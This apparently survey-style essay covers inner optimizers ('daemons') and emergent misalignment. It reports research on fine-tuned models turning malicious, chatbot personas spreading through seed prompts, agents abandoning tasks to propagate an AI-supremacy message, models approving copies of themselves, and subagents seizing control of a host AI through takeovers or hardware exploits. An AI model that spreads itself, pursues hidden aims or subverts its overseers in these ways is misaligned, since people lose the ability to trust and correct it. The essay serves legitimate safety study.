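Xu considers the speed prior, which also penalizes running time, as a partial solution. In the form Xu describes, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the running time, so each doubling adds about one bit to the penalty. The manipulated program in the worked example is ten bits shorter than the honest one, so it could take up to 1,024 times as many steps and still have at least as much weight. It might well need more steps than that, since the aliens have to evolve, learn physics and simulate other universes before they can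 broadcast anything useful.

But this penalty is mild. Even 2³⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could perform, would add only about 300 bits. A fast program that uses practical shortcuts to predict a camera's output might be millions of bits long, so a shorter program that simulates a universe could still get more weight than it.

A fixed limit on running time is much stricter. A reader of Wyeth's post proposed considering only programs of at most *N* bits that run for at most *T* steps. This version is computable and has a similar bound on total error, measured against the best program that meets the same restrictions. Another reader pointed out that any realistic limit would exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes far too much computation.

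Christiano's scenario would then require an alien universe that takes little computation to simulate and produces intelligent life quickly. Its inhabitants would have to predict our data within the remaining steps, using a computer inside the simulation that is therefore slower than the one running it. They would also have to do better than every program of similar length that spends all its steps on the prediction. This is much harder than in the original scenario, where computation time is unlimited.

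The second reader expected the restricted search to find efficient prediction methods, perhaps including a general learner with its own, better prior. If that learner had goals, it could predict well for as long as necessary and make errors only when they would serve those goals. The daemon would then be a learned optimizer rather than an inhabitant of a simulated universe. The first reader pointed to the limit on total error, but the second replied that such a program could stay well within it, and said they might pay $400 for a post explaining why the limit would rule such programs out.

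## Characters and self-spreading prompts in language models

The civilizations in Christiano's argument are hypothetical, but language models produce agent-like characters every day. No other large-scale simulator in use clearly does this. Some of these characters have surprised the developers, and in 2025 people began posting text online that led other people's chatbots to adopt much the same character. Whether a character has an aim of its own is a separate question from whether the text that produces it spreads, because either could happen without the other.

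### One predictor, many characters

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The people who wrote that text had different beliefs and goals, so a good prediction depends on who seems to be writing. For example, the model continues a furious customer's letter furiously and the company's reply politely. A writer known as Janus concluded that models trained only on prediction, such as GPT-3, are best understood as simulators. In this view, the customer is a character who wants a refund, and the model simulating that character does not share the goal. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to Janus's ideas, adds that a model usually has too little information to identify the true source of a text.

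Chatbots go through further training after this stage. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this later training draws out and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, someone using a chatbot is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing. This would explain some odd behaviour, such as promises that only a human character could keep. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, describes how the company's model Claude once promised to bring staff their snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

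Others doubt that "simulator" is the right word. Zack M. Davis accepts that these models predict text instead of imitating its writers, and doubts that they run a simulation step by step, but thinks Janus identified something important. Predicting a writer can be harder than being that writer. A web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the page probably chose the primes and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right reaches each product before its factors, so it would have to factor the number to predict what comes next.

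A very good predictor would therefore need abilities that none of its characters has. Those abilities might include a learned search with its own objective, so the predictor could contain a mesa-optimizer even if its characters are harmless.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of a character nobody asked for comes from Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including praise for dictators and suggestions of crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

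How often the broad misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the model's general behaviour. The misalignment largely disappeared in a control experiment where the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend partly on what the code implied about the character writing it.

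A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that it is writing as a careful assistant and a 1% probability that it is writing as a malicious one. The careful assistant would supply flawed code without a warning 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. One such example raises the probability of the malicious assistant to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code for a class, both assistants would have supplied it equally often, and the probabilities would not have changed.

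After 6,000 examples, this calculation would rule out almost everything except the malicious assistant, but the model that Betley and colleagues trained still gave acceptable answers most of the time. Perhaps a careless programmer fits the examples just as well as a malicious one. Nadaf also describes a rival explanation that doesn't involve inferring a character, in which fine-tuning changes the model in whatever ways help with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated answers.

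*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

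The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that training drew on a character the model could already represent. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code.

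### Persona features inside the models

To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the network's activity down into about 2.1 million separate features. They picked the 1,000 features that had become most active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model behaved. The most influential feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

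Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens other features. According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), the feature that weakens most is most active at the start of a chatbot's reply and is associated with clear, practical advice. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But weakening features of this kind in the original model often did little to make it malicious, so losing the usual character doesn't seem to be enough to produce a malicious one.

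The villain persona may come from ordinary training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with the features linked to misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

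Nadaf looked for such a structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in its activity between the two readings was similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

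These results support the idea that fine-tuning draws on an existing character, but blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have interfered with the training as a whole. In addition, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time in this model, no more than the same code in an educational setting (4.5–8.0%), so the difference from the control that made the original result striking did not appear.

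### An aim or only a style?

Nadaf found that about 82% of the shared persona pattern lay outside a similar pattern for writing style, so the character is more than a tone of voice. But it need not have an aim, meaning an outcome it works towards even when circumstances change. Recklessness, for example, is a trait, and a reckless adviser need not be trying to achieve anything in particular.

The effect is also uneven, which counts against a single aim. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment varies from question to question, and that the model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. This pattern fits a stock villain character that appears more readily in some conversations than in others. An agent with a plan would also have reason to behave well on some questions, but nobody has shown that the bad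 answers serve a common goal.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence of a preference. The researchers gave models descriptions of themselves as something that can exist in several copies, then asked whether they approved of copying their current deployment when the copy would not help with the task. Approval rose from 15% in the original models to between 42% and 53%. Part of the rise came from a general tolerance of copying, since approval for copying an unrelated deployment also rose, from zero to between 13% and 29%. But the models' preference for their own copies grew too, although nothing in the descriptions told them to want copies.

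Approving a copy falls far short of working to produce one. To be a daemon, a character would have to look for ways to get what it prefers. A capable model can do the planning, as it does when it plays a character who plans, and the planning has more effect when the character has tools and time. The character normally disappears when the conversation ends, unless something preserves the text that created it.

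### The chatbot personas of 2025

In her September 2025 LessWrong post *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez described characters that seemed to be preserved in this way. The typical user reported having "awakened" a chatbot, usually GPT-4o, and was soon posting long manifestos on its behalf about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness. Many users also posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, or "spores", longer records meant to restore a particular persona.

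Lopez collected the cases by hand, looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. This is a reasonable way to discover a phenomenon, but it can't show how common it is, because people who kept their persona to themselves would not appear. Lopez names heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but there was no comparison group to show how common these are among other users, so it's unclear how much they matter.

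Lopez considers most of the personas parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs, but notes that some cases seem harmless or even helpful. Lopez discusses several explanations, from personas that simply want friendship to a deliberate attempt at takeover, and thinks the parasitic behaviour most likely emerged without planning, through characters that are usually not malicious themselves.

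The blogger nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in the comments, which was that people spread the texts because they believe them. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a sentient being in distress has an obvious reason to post its appeals. Nostalgebraist compared calling this infection to describing Christianity as a peculiar text that makes people build large halls and read it aloud, without mentioning what Christians believe.

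Another reader found that kind of description useful, because a claim that spreads well does so whether or not it is true. Nostalgebraist replied that the text spreads because people choose to spread it, so a theory that doesn't explain why they choose this text over hundreds of others can't predict what will spread. Lopez answered that good motives don't rule out parasitism, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might also feel happy and want to share the feeling.

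Both sides can be right. A text could be a replicator, like a virus, even if its hosts do all the copying. But people may copy it for their own reasons, so we don't need to suppose that the persona planned any of it.

### Copying, variation and differential spread

A replicator can evolve only if its copies resemble it because they descend from it, the copies vary in ways that later copies inherit, and some variants spread better than others because of those differences.

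Users certainly copy the seeds, but it is less clear that they copy the personas. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5 and got the expected kind of persona about half the time, but thinks almost any model will produce one if the user tries. One reader compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information because the other proteins could already take the misfolded shape. A seed might similarly trigger a character the model already contains.

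Lopez's own evidence partly supports this. The main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find insights they thought were their own on other people's pages. If the themes did arise independently, a resemblance between two personas doesn't show that one descends from the other.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in texts meant to spread between AI agents. It compared texts that a model had just written with texts that had survived selection for spreading. Resonance, waves or echoes came up in 29% of the new texts and 22% of the survivors. Consciousness or persistence came up in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the survivors. Most of the shared themes were present before selection began.

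On the other hand, one of Lopez's readers, describing a months-long personal episode, reported bringing out the same persona in models from five companies. Researchers could test how much of the persona comes from the seed and how much from the model by giving several seeds to one model and one seed to several models. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

The seeds vary because users and their chatbots rewrite them and try them out, but nobody has traced which versions descend from which. There is even less evidence that some versions spread more than others. Showing that would require counts of competing versions over time. Changes in the chatbot fit Lopez's timeline at least as well as the arrival of a catchier text does. Cases rose sharply in early April 2025, shortly after an update to GPT-4o, and declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew that model for a few days.

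*Persona Parasitology* uses the biology of parasites to argue that the replicator in these cases is the pattern of text and ideas, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could sincerely want peaceful coexistence and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. The essay predicts that versions will specialize, some in long private relationships, which require a user who can keep functioning, and others in mass posting, which can succeed even while doing more harm. Personas that still looked uniform in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. No published survey seems to have checked, and the essay concedes that there may have been too few generations to tell.

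### Networks of AI agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues removed human users from the process. In one experiment, six AI agents worked together on a programming project, and one began with instructions to promote an idea. In another, pairs of agents exchanged messages, and the system then wiped their memory of the conversation, leaving only their files. Some ideas passed through ten successive agents.

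The messages changed as they spread. One began as an appeal for AI rights and ended as a general promise to treat other minds as real. Another began as praise for American technology and ended as praise for the type of computer the agents ran on. The messages spread just as well after the original idea had faded, which fits the claim that a text can spread well regardless of the views it expresses. Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones, and longer runs gave some evidence of adaptation through selection.

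These texts therefore meet the three conditions, at least in the laboratory. The researchers created and selected them, so they did not arise unbidden. But they do show how a replicator can use its host's intelligence, which no self-copying program in the soup experiments did. In the trials with a message about AI supremacy, some agents stopped working on their project, wrote programs to spread the message and discussed how to deal with agents that had not joined. The model planned how to pursue the aim it got from the text. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

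Whether a message keeps spreading depends on how many agents each carrier meets, and can also depend on whether the message can be written into an agent's standing instructions. Agents passed a message on in 55% of attempts if it had reached the file that holds those instructions, and in 17% if it was only in another file. Suppose each carrier meets three new agents. At the 55% rate, it produces an average of 1.65 new carriers, so one carrier leads to about 12 in the fifth generation. At the 17% rate, it produces an average of 0.51, and the message soon dies out.

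A short warning about self-spreading ideas was enough to make agents almost completely immune. More than 150 attempts to write a message that could get around the warning produced none that spread beyond one agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted without a warning, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so greater ability does not guarantee resistance. Agents with work to do were also less likely to pass a message on, mostly because they got distracted.

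Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism and to write manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) checked whether the agents were acting on their own. Their software normally wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% posted regularly and 54.8% irregularly, with the rest in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li examined clearly began with an autonomous agent.

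Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for self-spreading messages and found about 2,000 attempts by some 400 accounts. In the most prominent case, seven accounts with closely synchronized schedules wrote most of the posts. Some other agents followed the instructions, but posting died down when those seven stopped, so the message had probably spread only one step beyond them. Crustafarianism lasted a little longer without its main promoter, though people who had read about it may have helped sustain it.

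One reason for the failure may be that agents copy each other poorly. In threads started by autonomous agents, Li found that distinctive content had a half-life of 0.72 levels of reply, so only about 38% remains after one level and 6% after three. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise found that direct interaction did not make agents more alike. Agents do affect one another in the short term. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that hostile posts led to more conflict in the replies, and that after agents received many upvotes, their posts moved away from their stated personas. But *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes the personality file as the main influence on behaviour, and some agents can edit that file.

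*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) examines the copying of whole models rather than texts. It shows that a small language model can reproduce with inherited variation, but another language model deliberately designed its first ancestor. The smallest model that managed to write such an ancestor had 27 billion parameters, about 45 times as many as the only real language model in the copying tests. That smaller model could not pass on its full abilities within the available computing budget.

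Text could also spread more slowly, through training data. Some of the manifestos Lopez collected were explicitly meant to reach future models. One reader recalled discussing this possibility in 2022, when a common reason for doubting that models could influence their own training was that they had no control over the data. They gain some control if people post their writing online and developers train the next models on it. Lopez recommends keeping the Spiral material out of training data. *Persona Parasitology* agrees that this would probably help, but says it would leave the other routes open and that filters might select for versions that are harder to recognize.

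## Whether a superintelligence would breed agents in its own computations

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would probably run much larger searches and simulations than any language model does. It would also want to keep hostile agents out of them, and it would be better at this than human developers are. In February 2017 Jessica Taylor wrote two posts about whether the larger scale or the greater skill would matter more. In the first, she argued that an ideal agent should be in little danger from its own computations. In the second, twelve days later, she thought that even the most efficient agents would probably have daemons and would have to spend some of their resources fighting them.

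### The rocket to Neptune

*Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes an agent that asks simulated aliens to design a rocket to Neptune. A working rocket would help with almost any plan, including the aliens' own, so they have a reason to supply one. Taylor questioned why the agent would need to ask. The aliens' thoughts are calculations on the agent's own computer, so it seems odd that thinking about aliens who think about rockets should work better than thinking about rockets. She noted that people could end up in a similar position, since with enough computing power, their easiest way to solve hard mathematical problems might be to build an AGI that doesn't share their goals.

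In Taylor's toy model, agent A wants the rocket, and agent B is the civilization that A simulates. A rocket design is a string of bits, which can be more or less successful and more or less treacherous. A cares about both but mostly about success, so it would rather have a treacherous rocket that flies than a loyal one that doesn't. B prefers treachery. A and B start with different mathematical information. B uses its information to compose a message, and A learns the message by running the simulation, then chooses a design.

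To make success hard, Taylor uses a hash function, which scrambles any string in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. A design is successful if its hash starts with 100 zeros, and treacherous if the design itself starts with a 1. A has no information. B has two successful designs, one starting with a 0 and the other with a 1. B sends the treacherous design, and A checks the hash, finds the 100 zeros and builds the rocket.

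A has no realistic alternative to B's design. About one string in 2¹⁰⁰ has a suitable hash, so a computer that tested a billion billion designs per second would need about 40,000 years on average to find one. Checking B's design takes a single calculation. Suppose A assigns a value of 2 to a loyal rocket that flies, 1 to a treacherous one that flies, and 0 to any failure. Searching without B is then worth almost nothing to A, B's message is worth 1, and B's information would be worth 2.

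A can see the first bit in this model, so it isn't deceived. Taylor assumes that both agents follow causal decision theory, which judges each action by its effects. Once the message has arrived, the only effect of refusing it is to lose the rocket, so A accepts the treachery. A might do better with a known policy of refusing every design that starts with a 1, but only if B also gains from a loyal rocket and so has a reason to send one.

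### What the agent can learn from its simulation

The danger disappears if A can read B's information. A then has both designs, picks the loyal one and ignores B's message, so B has no influence. Since A runs the simulation, both designs must be somewhere in its memory. Taylor thought an ideal agent should in principle be able to learn every mathematical fact its simulation learns, and found it "pretty weird" for the model to assume that such an agent can't.

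A can easily read B's information when it consists of two strings, but a real civilization's knowledge of rocketry would be scattered across many simulated brains and libraries, in a language A might first have to learn. To find the relevant facts, A might have to do much of the work it ran the simulation to avoid.

Taylor pointed out that logical inductors have a version of this problem. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which small programs, called traders, bet on them. A trader can compute a fact before the market's prices reflect it, and the fact then affects the inductor's probabilities only through the trader's bets. Taylor suggested that it might be possible to design an algorithm that takes account of every fact that any of its parts computes.

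The discussion under the post was mainly about how much computation this would take. One participant imagined an agent that needs 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem exactly but has a shortcut that takes *n*² steps and has a small, unknown bias. For *n* = 60, that is about a billion billion steps compared with 3,600. If the agent doesn't fully understand the shortcut, it might reasonably treat it as a hostile agent with private information. The reply was that the agent must have some reason to trust the shortcut, which would probably let it learn the shortcut's information. But learning it might also take an unreasonable amount of time. Another participant guessed that an inductor could probably extract all the information from its traders, but not while running efficiently.

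Christiano's puzzle about the smallest circuit, in *Open question*, is an easier version of the same problem. The smallest circuit benefits from the best possible method of extracting what a daemon knows, even if nobody could ever find that method. A superintelligence would have to find it, and with little enough computation to make the search worthwhile. Taylor's argument therefore seems right for an agent with unlimited computing time, but such an agent could also find the rocket by itself. For an agent with limited time, the argument shows only that a daemon's advantage depends on how hard its knowledge is to extract.

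### An immune system

In her second post, Taylor accepted this limit. She still thought an agent could sometimes protect itself by learning what its subagents know, but no longer thought this would always work. The most efficient possible agent would then have daemons and would devote part of its resources to countermeasures, which she called an immune system.

She pictured the agent as a tree. An agent at the top has the overall goal and gives narrower goals to subagents, which give still narrower goals to their own subagents. A goal may change each time it passes down a level. Suppose there are ten levels below the top, every agent has ten subagents, and each handover has a 1% chance of corrupting the goal. On average, about 9.6% of the ten billion agents at the bottom will have goals affected by at least one corrupted handover.

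Taylor suspected that at least one defence against daemons is compatible with maximum efficiency. Suppose daemons take over an AI system. They now have to run it, and they face the same threat from other daemons. If they have no defences, other daemons displace them, and the takeovers continue until an agent with effective defences is in charge. That agent is efficient even though its defences use resources, so the original agent could presumably have used the same defences. Taylor presented this as a rough argument and noted that it assumes the takeovers eventually end.

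Her analogy was cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it cannot then gather food as a whale does, and it would need protection against cancers of its own. Any organism that lived like a whale would have to devote resources to fighting cancer, so cancer is no worse for whales than for whatever might replace them. Similarly, an AI would need an immune system whatever its values, so that need would not put AIs with one set of values at a disadvantage to AIs with another.

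This does not help a whale that has cancer. Whales evolved their defences over many generations, because those that died young left fewer descendants. A single superintelligence would have no predecessors whose failures had shaped its defences, so it would have to design good enough ones in advance. Some goals may also be easier to protect than others. A subagent can check a 20-bit goal against the original each time the goal is passed on, but nobody knows how to write down human values in a form that allows this check.

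### A flaw that the agent doesn't care about

Taylor found one kind of agent whose defences against daemons would have a predictable gap. Some proposals for safe AI give the system a purely mathematical goal, such as maximizing a quantity in an idealized computer. The physical computer that runs the system can behave in ways an idealized one would not. In a row hammer attack, for instance, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to change.

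An agent that cares only about the idealized computer would defend itself only against attacks possible on that computer. It would guard against subagents that go wrong because of errors in its approximations, but not against row hammer attacks, which flip bits in physical memory. A subagent could use such an attack to change the agent's goals or records. Lenat's protected code in EURISKO would have the same weakness on a machine vulnerable to row hammer, since a rule that flipped the right bits could alter the code without permission.

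Taylor added that efficient reasoning about mathematics usually involves some learning from experience, which might lead the agent to discover the hardware fault anyway. She was arguing that a fault may have adversarial consequences. An ordinary memory error changes a random bit, and most such changes benefit no one. But if subagents compete for influence, those whose errors happen to benefit them will spread. The Z80 soup shows that blind selection can exploit an unintended difference between a test and normal operation, so the subagents may not need to understand the hardware.

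One possible remedy is to give the agent a general preference to have little effect on anything, which would give it some reason to avoid disturbing the physical world even though nobody had managed to describe that world in its goal. Taylor mentioned this only as a possibility, and it would not by itself close the gap in the immune system.

### What security costs

An agent could also give up some efficiency for better protection. Taylor thought this would require an argument that the loss wouldn't cripple the agent, and she used human society to show why one might be hard to find. Suppose the world spends 10% more on security to avoid being taken over by nations. Each nation then spends 10% more to protect itself from its cities, each city does the same to protect itself from individuals, and so on down to the parts of cells, so total spending rises by far more than 10%.

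The total increase depends on whether the overheads add or compound. They add if the extra security at each level takes 10% of the original budget. They compound if each level must also protect the security added at the other levels, because that security can be corrupted too. The table gives the total budget as a multiple of the original.

| Levels | If the costs add | If the costs compound |
|---|---|---|
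| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 117 |

With ten levels the difference is modest, and a developer with a comfortable lead might tolerate either overhead. But a larger agent would probably have more levels. If every agent has ten subagents, a system with a trillion times as many agents at the bottom has 12 more levels. Going from ten levels to 22 raises what the system needs from 2.0 to 3.2 times the original budget if the overheads add, and from 2.6 to 8.1 times if they compound. No fixed factor covers systems of every size in either case.

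Taylor was unsure how realistic this picture is. It may overstate the computation needed for protection, because an agent doesn't have to protect every level equally. In the tree with ten billion agents at the bottom, the top six levels contain only about one agent in 100,000. Even very thorough checks there would add almost nothing to the total computation, provided that each agent does a similar amount of work, and they would prevent the corruptions that affect the most subagents. If subagents can only return answers, an error at the bottom affects one small task, so the bottom levels can be left fairly unprotected. But if subagents can alter their neighbours or superiors, every level needs protection.

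### Daemons all the way down

Christiano replied that the series of takeovers might never end. He found it "relatively plausible" that it is "daemons all the way down", and that a sophisticated daemon would accept that its own daemons may overtake it, since it also gains by overtaking others. Every takeover has a winner and a loser, so gains and losses balance across the whole population.

Some daemons might build immune systems, so that they could take over their superiors without being vulnerable themselves. Christiano thought that strong enough competition inside the system would eliminate these daemons, because their defences would slow them down. If the slowdown compounded over ten levels, a protected daemon would take 2.6 times as long as an unprotected one to do the same work. This part of the argument is uncertain, because a slow agent that keeps its position may still outlast a fast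 one that soon loses it. Christiano's conclusion holds only if the disadvantage of being slower outweighs the benefit of lasting longer.

If Christiano is right, the values someone builds into an efficient AI will have little effect on what it finally does. The AI will pursue a "grand bargain" among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have. An agent from the population of daemons gains as much as it loses on average, but no daemons in that population hold human values, so an AI that starts with human values can only lose. Christiano saw one indirect way out, in which people would refuse to build such an AI until they had confirmed that agents with the daemons' values would compensate them. He thought this too confusing for people to sort out.

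He considered this the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines the thesis as a claim about the whole range of possible agents, which doesn't require every design to work equally well with every goal. This form of the thesis would survive, because a slower AI with human values and a resource-intensive immune system would still be a possible agent. But Christiano's scenario would refute the stronger claim that an AI can pursue any goal as efficiently as any other, which is the claim that matters to people building AI in competition with one another.

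Christiano thought the overhead was quite unlikely to cause an unrecoverable problem for present-day developers, even if it grows with the logarithm of an agent's complexity, as it does when overheads add in the tree. But overhead that grows this way would rule out any proof that a safe AI can be as efficient as an unsafe one at every scale.

### Whether a well-built mind would have daemons at all

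Another participant doubted that daemons would arise at all. Many powerful optimization algorithms don't seem to create optimizers inside themselves, and a well-constructed mind might not either. The human visual system solves very hard problems, yet it never seems to try to take over. The participant thought it would be silly to call an optical illusion a daemon, and that using daemons to explain psychological disorders would be mostly speculation.

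The visual system is good evidence that a system can have sophisticated parts that don't conflict. But it has a narrow task, little information about how its output affects its own future, and a long history of natural selection among whole animals. An animal whose visual system misled it for its own ends would probably have died young. A participant in a later discussion agreed that deception by the visual system would be strange, but thought that more abstract parts of the mind do something similar fairly often. For example, a story that a person tells about themselves may persist by influencing which evidence they notice, even when the story harms them.

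A superintelligence could probably build much of itself from parts that, like the visual system, do narrow jobs without modeling the whole system. Christiano's scenario seems most relevant to the remaining work, such as research, strategy and designing new programs, where an agent may get the best results from a subagent that plans. Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's work would be like this. Taylor's and Christiano's arguments describe what might happen in such work but give little reason to think it must happen.

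### Arbital's four conditions

Arbital gives designers four conditions, each of which would prevent dangerous daemons. At least one has to hold wherever the AI applies optimization pressure. This is hard to achieve in a system that runs many searches. If an AI runs 10,000 independent searches, each with a 99.99% chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is about 37%.

One condition is that the pressure is too weak to create daemons and that people reliably know this. According to Arbital in about 2016, the pressure on all existing systems seemed weak enough, but Arbital did not claim that anyone could be sure. The researchers who found search inside the Sokoban network in 2025 had missed it a year earlier, which suggests that it is hard to be sure.

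A search under weak pressure may stop at a simple solution before it reaches one that plans. One reader questioned why weaker pressure should help, since an optimizer that works partly for itself should find strict standards harder to meet, but a downstream daemon gives up very little by meeting them. A superintelligence is useful because it optimizes strongly, so only some of its parts could run under weak pressure. Weak pressure also offers no protection against simulated agents such as Taylor's aliens.

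Arbital's next condition is that the search considers only candidates too limited to contain a daemon, however strongly the search optimizes. They can't be Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory) or general in some other way. Arbital's example is a network with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons, which "will probably not erupt daemons". This is the most attractive of the four conditions because it doesn't depend on measuring the optimization pressure or trusting the AI.

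But ruling out Turing-completeness is not enough. The chess network Leela isn't Turing-complete, since it chooses each move in a fixed number of steps, yet it still looks ahead. Safe parts can also form an unsafe whole. For example, a network that can do only a little calculation at a time may do much more if it can write down its results and read them back. A researcher in self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data, argued that the system's model of the world can be a passive store of concepts, with no aims, if its designers fix the learning method and the form of the model beforehand. A critic worried that a daemon could arise earlier, during the search for a good model, particularly when the data include the words of people who plan.

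The AI itself could also prevent daemons, if it understands optimization well enough to avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons. This might cover simulated aliens, because the AI would recognize that an accurate simulation of them reasons too. But it is hard to define what counts as reasoning. If the designers add a rule against one type of daemon, a strong search may find the nearest type that the rule doesn't cover, which Arbital calls the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. For example, a rule against programs that compare complete plans might allow a program that builds and erases partial plans. The AI's understanding would also come too late to prevent daemons that arise earlier in its training.

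The remaining condition allows subagents, provided that they share all the goals and safety properties of the original. If the AI has a limited task, has little effect on anything else and stops when someone presses a button, every subagent must work on the same task, have just as little effect and stop at the same button press. Arbital adds that the subagents must not optimize too hard in combination with the original. The small effects of a thousand subagents could add up to a very large one.

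An AI may be unable to prove that its subagents meet this condition. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) treats simulating an optimizer as a way of creating one, and applies earlier work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on agents that build other agents. Suppose a parent agent wants to be certain that all its child's actions will serve goal G. The parent might inspect the child's design and establish that the child acts only after proving, from its own axioms, that the action leads to G.

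The parent must also know that whatever the child proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove this about itself in general, so a parent can't prove it about a child that reasons from the same axioms. It may be able to if the child's axioms are weaker, but then each generation needs weaker axioms than the one before, which would be a serious limitation in a tree with many levels.

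This is an obstacle to certainty, even in a world the parent knows completely. The parent can still be very confident in a child, or check the child's actions one at a time. Taylor's agent A can confirm that a rocket will fly without trusting the aliens. But A can check for treachery only because the toy model puts the treachery in the first bit, and a real design could hide it anywhere.

### Simulated people as victims

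Agents inside a superintelligence might also need protection from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the term "mind crime" for cases in which an AI's own thinking does moral harm, for example because it contains trillions of conscious beings who suffer. Arbital's *Mindcrime* lists several ways this could happen. The best way to predict people may be to build models so detailed that they are people too. An AI might simulate alien civilizations because it suspects that they are simulating it, and Christiano's argument about the universal prior could give it a reason to suspect this. The most efficient design for some part of the AI may also involve conscious subagents.

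The introduction to Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI trying to understand a man called Fred. If Fred may be unhappy, the AI might consider thousands or millions of hypotheses about unhappy versions of him. Running such a hypothesis could itself involve suffering, and the AI would discard most of them as it got new evidence. Suppose it starts with about a million versions and each observation rules out half, so that only one is left after 20 observations. If the versions are conscious and the AI erases those it rules out, it will have killed about a million people.

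The AI wouldn't need to be hostile to Fred, or even to affect anything outside its own computer. It might do this for an ordinary purpose, such as guessing what somebody meant by unclear instructions. Sealing the AI in a box and making it prefer to have little effect on the outside world would therefore not prevent mind crime.

All this assumes that simulated people can be conscious. In *Reality+*, David Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that tortures simulated humans, with fully simulated brains, to see how real people would react. Chalmers writes that a natural response is to consider the torture horrific if the simulated humans are conscious and suffer, and perhaps acceptable if they are not conscious and do not suffer. An AI may also be able to predict a person without simulating a brain, just as a friend can often guess what someone will say. It is an open question how detailed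 a model has to be before it is conscious.

Some people now use the term "mind crime" more broadly. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, discusses a 2025 book by Nathan Rourke that defines it as the potential abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds. This would include mistreatment by people, whereas Bostrom was concerned with harm that an AI does simply by thinking.

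Measures against daemons can harm these possible victims. An immune system that deletes corrupted subagents would kill them if they are conscious, and an agent that reads everything its simulated aliens know would leave them no privacy. Arbital's condition that subagents share the original's goals would not protect them, because sharing those goals does not make a subagent less able to suffer. Creating no other minds would address both the risk of daemons and the harm to victims, but the AI would lose whatever those minds could have worked out for it.
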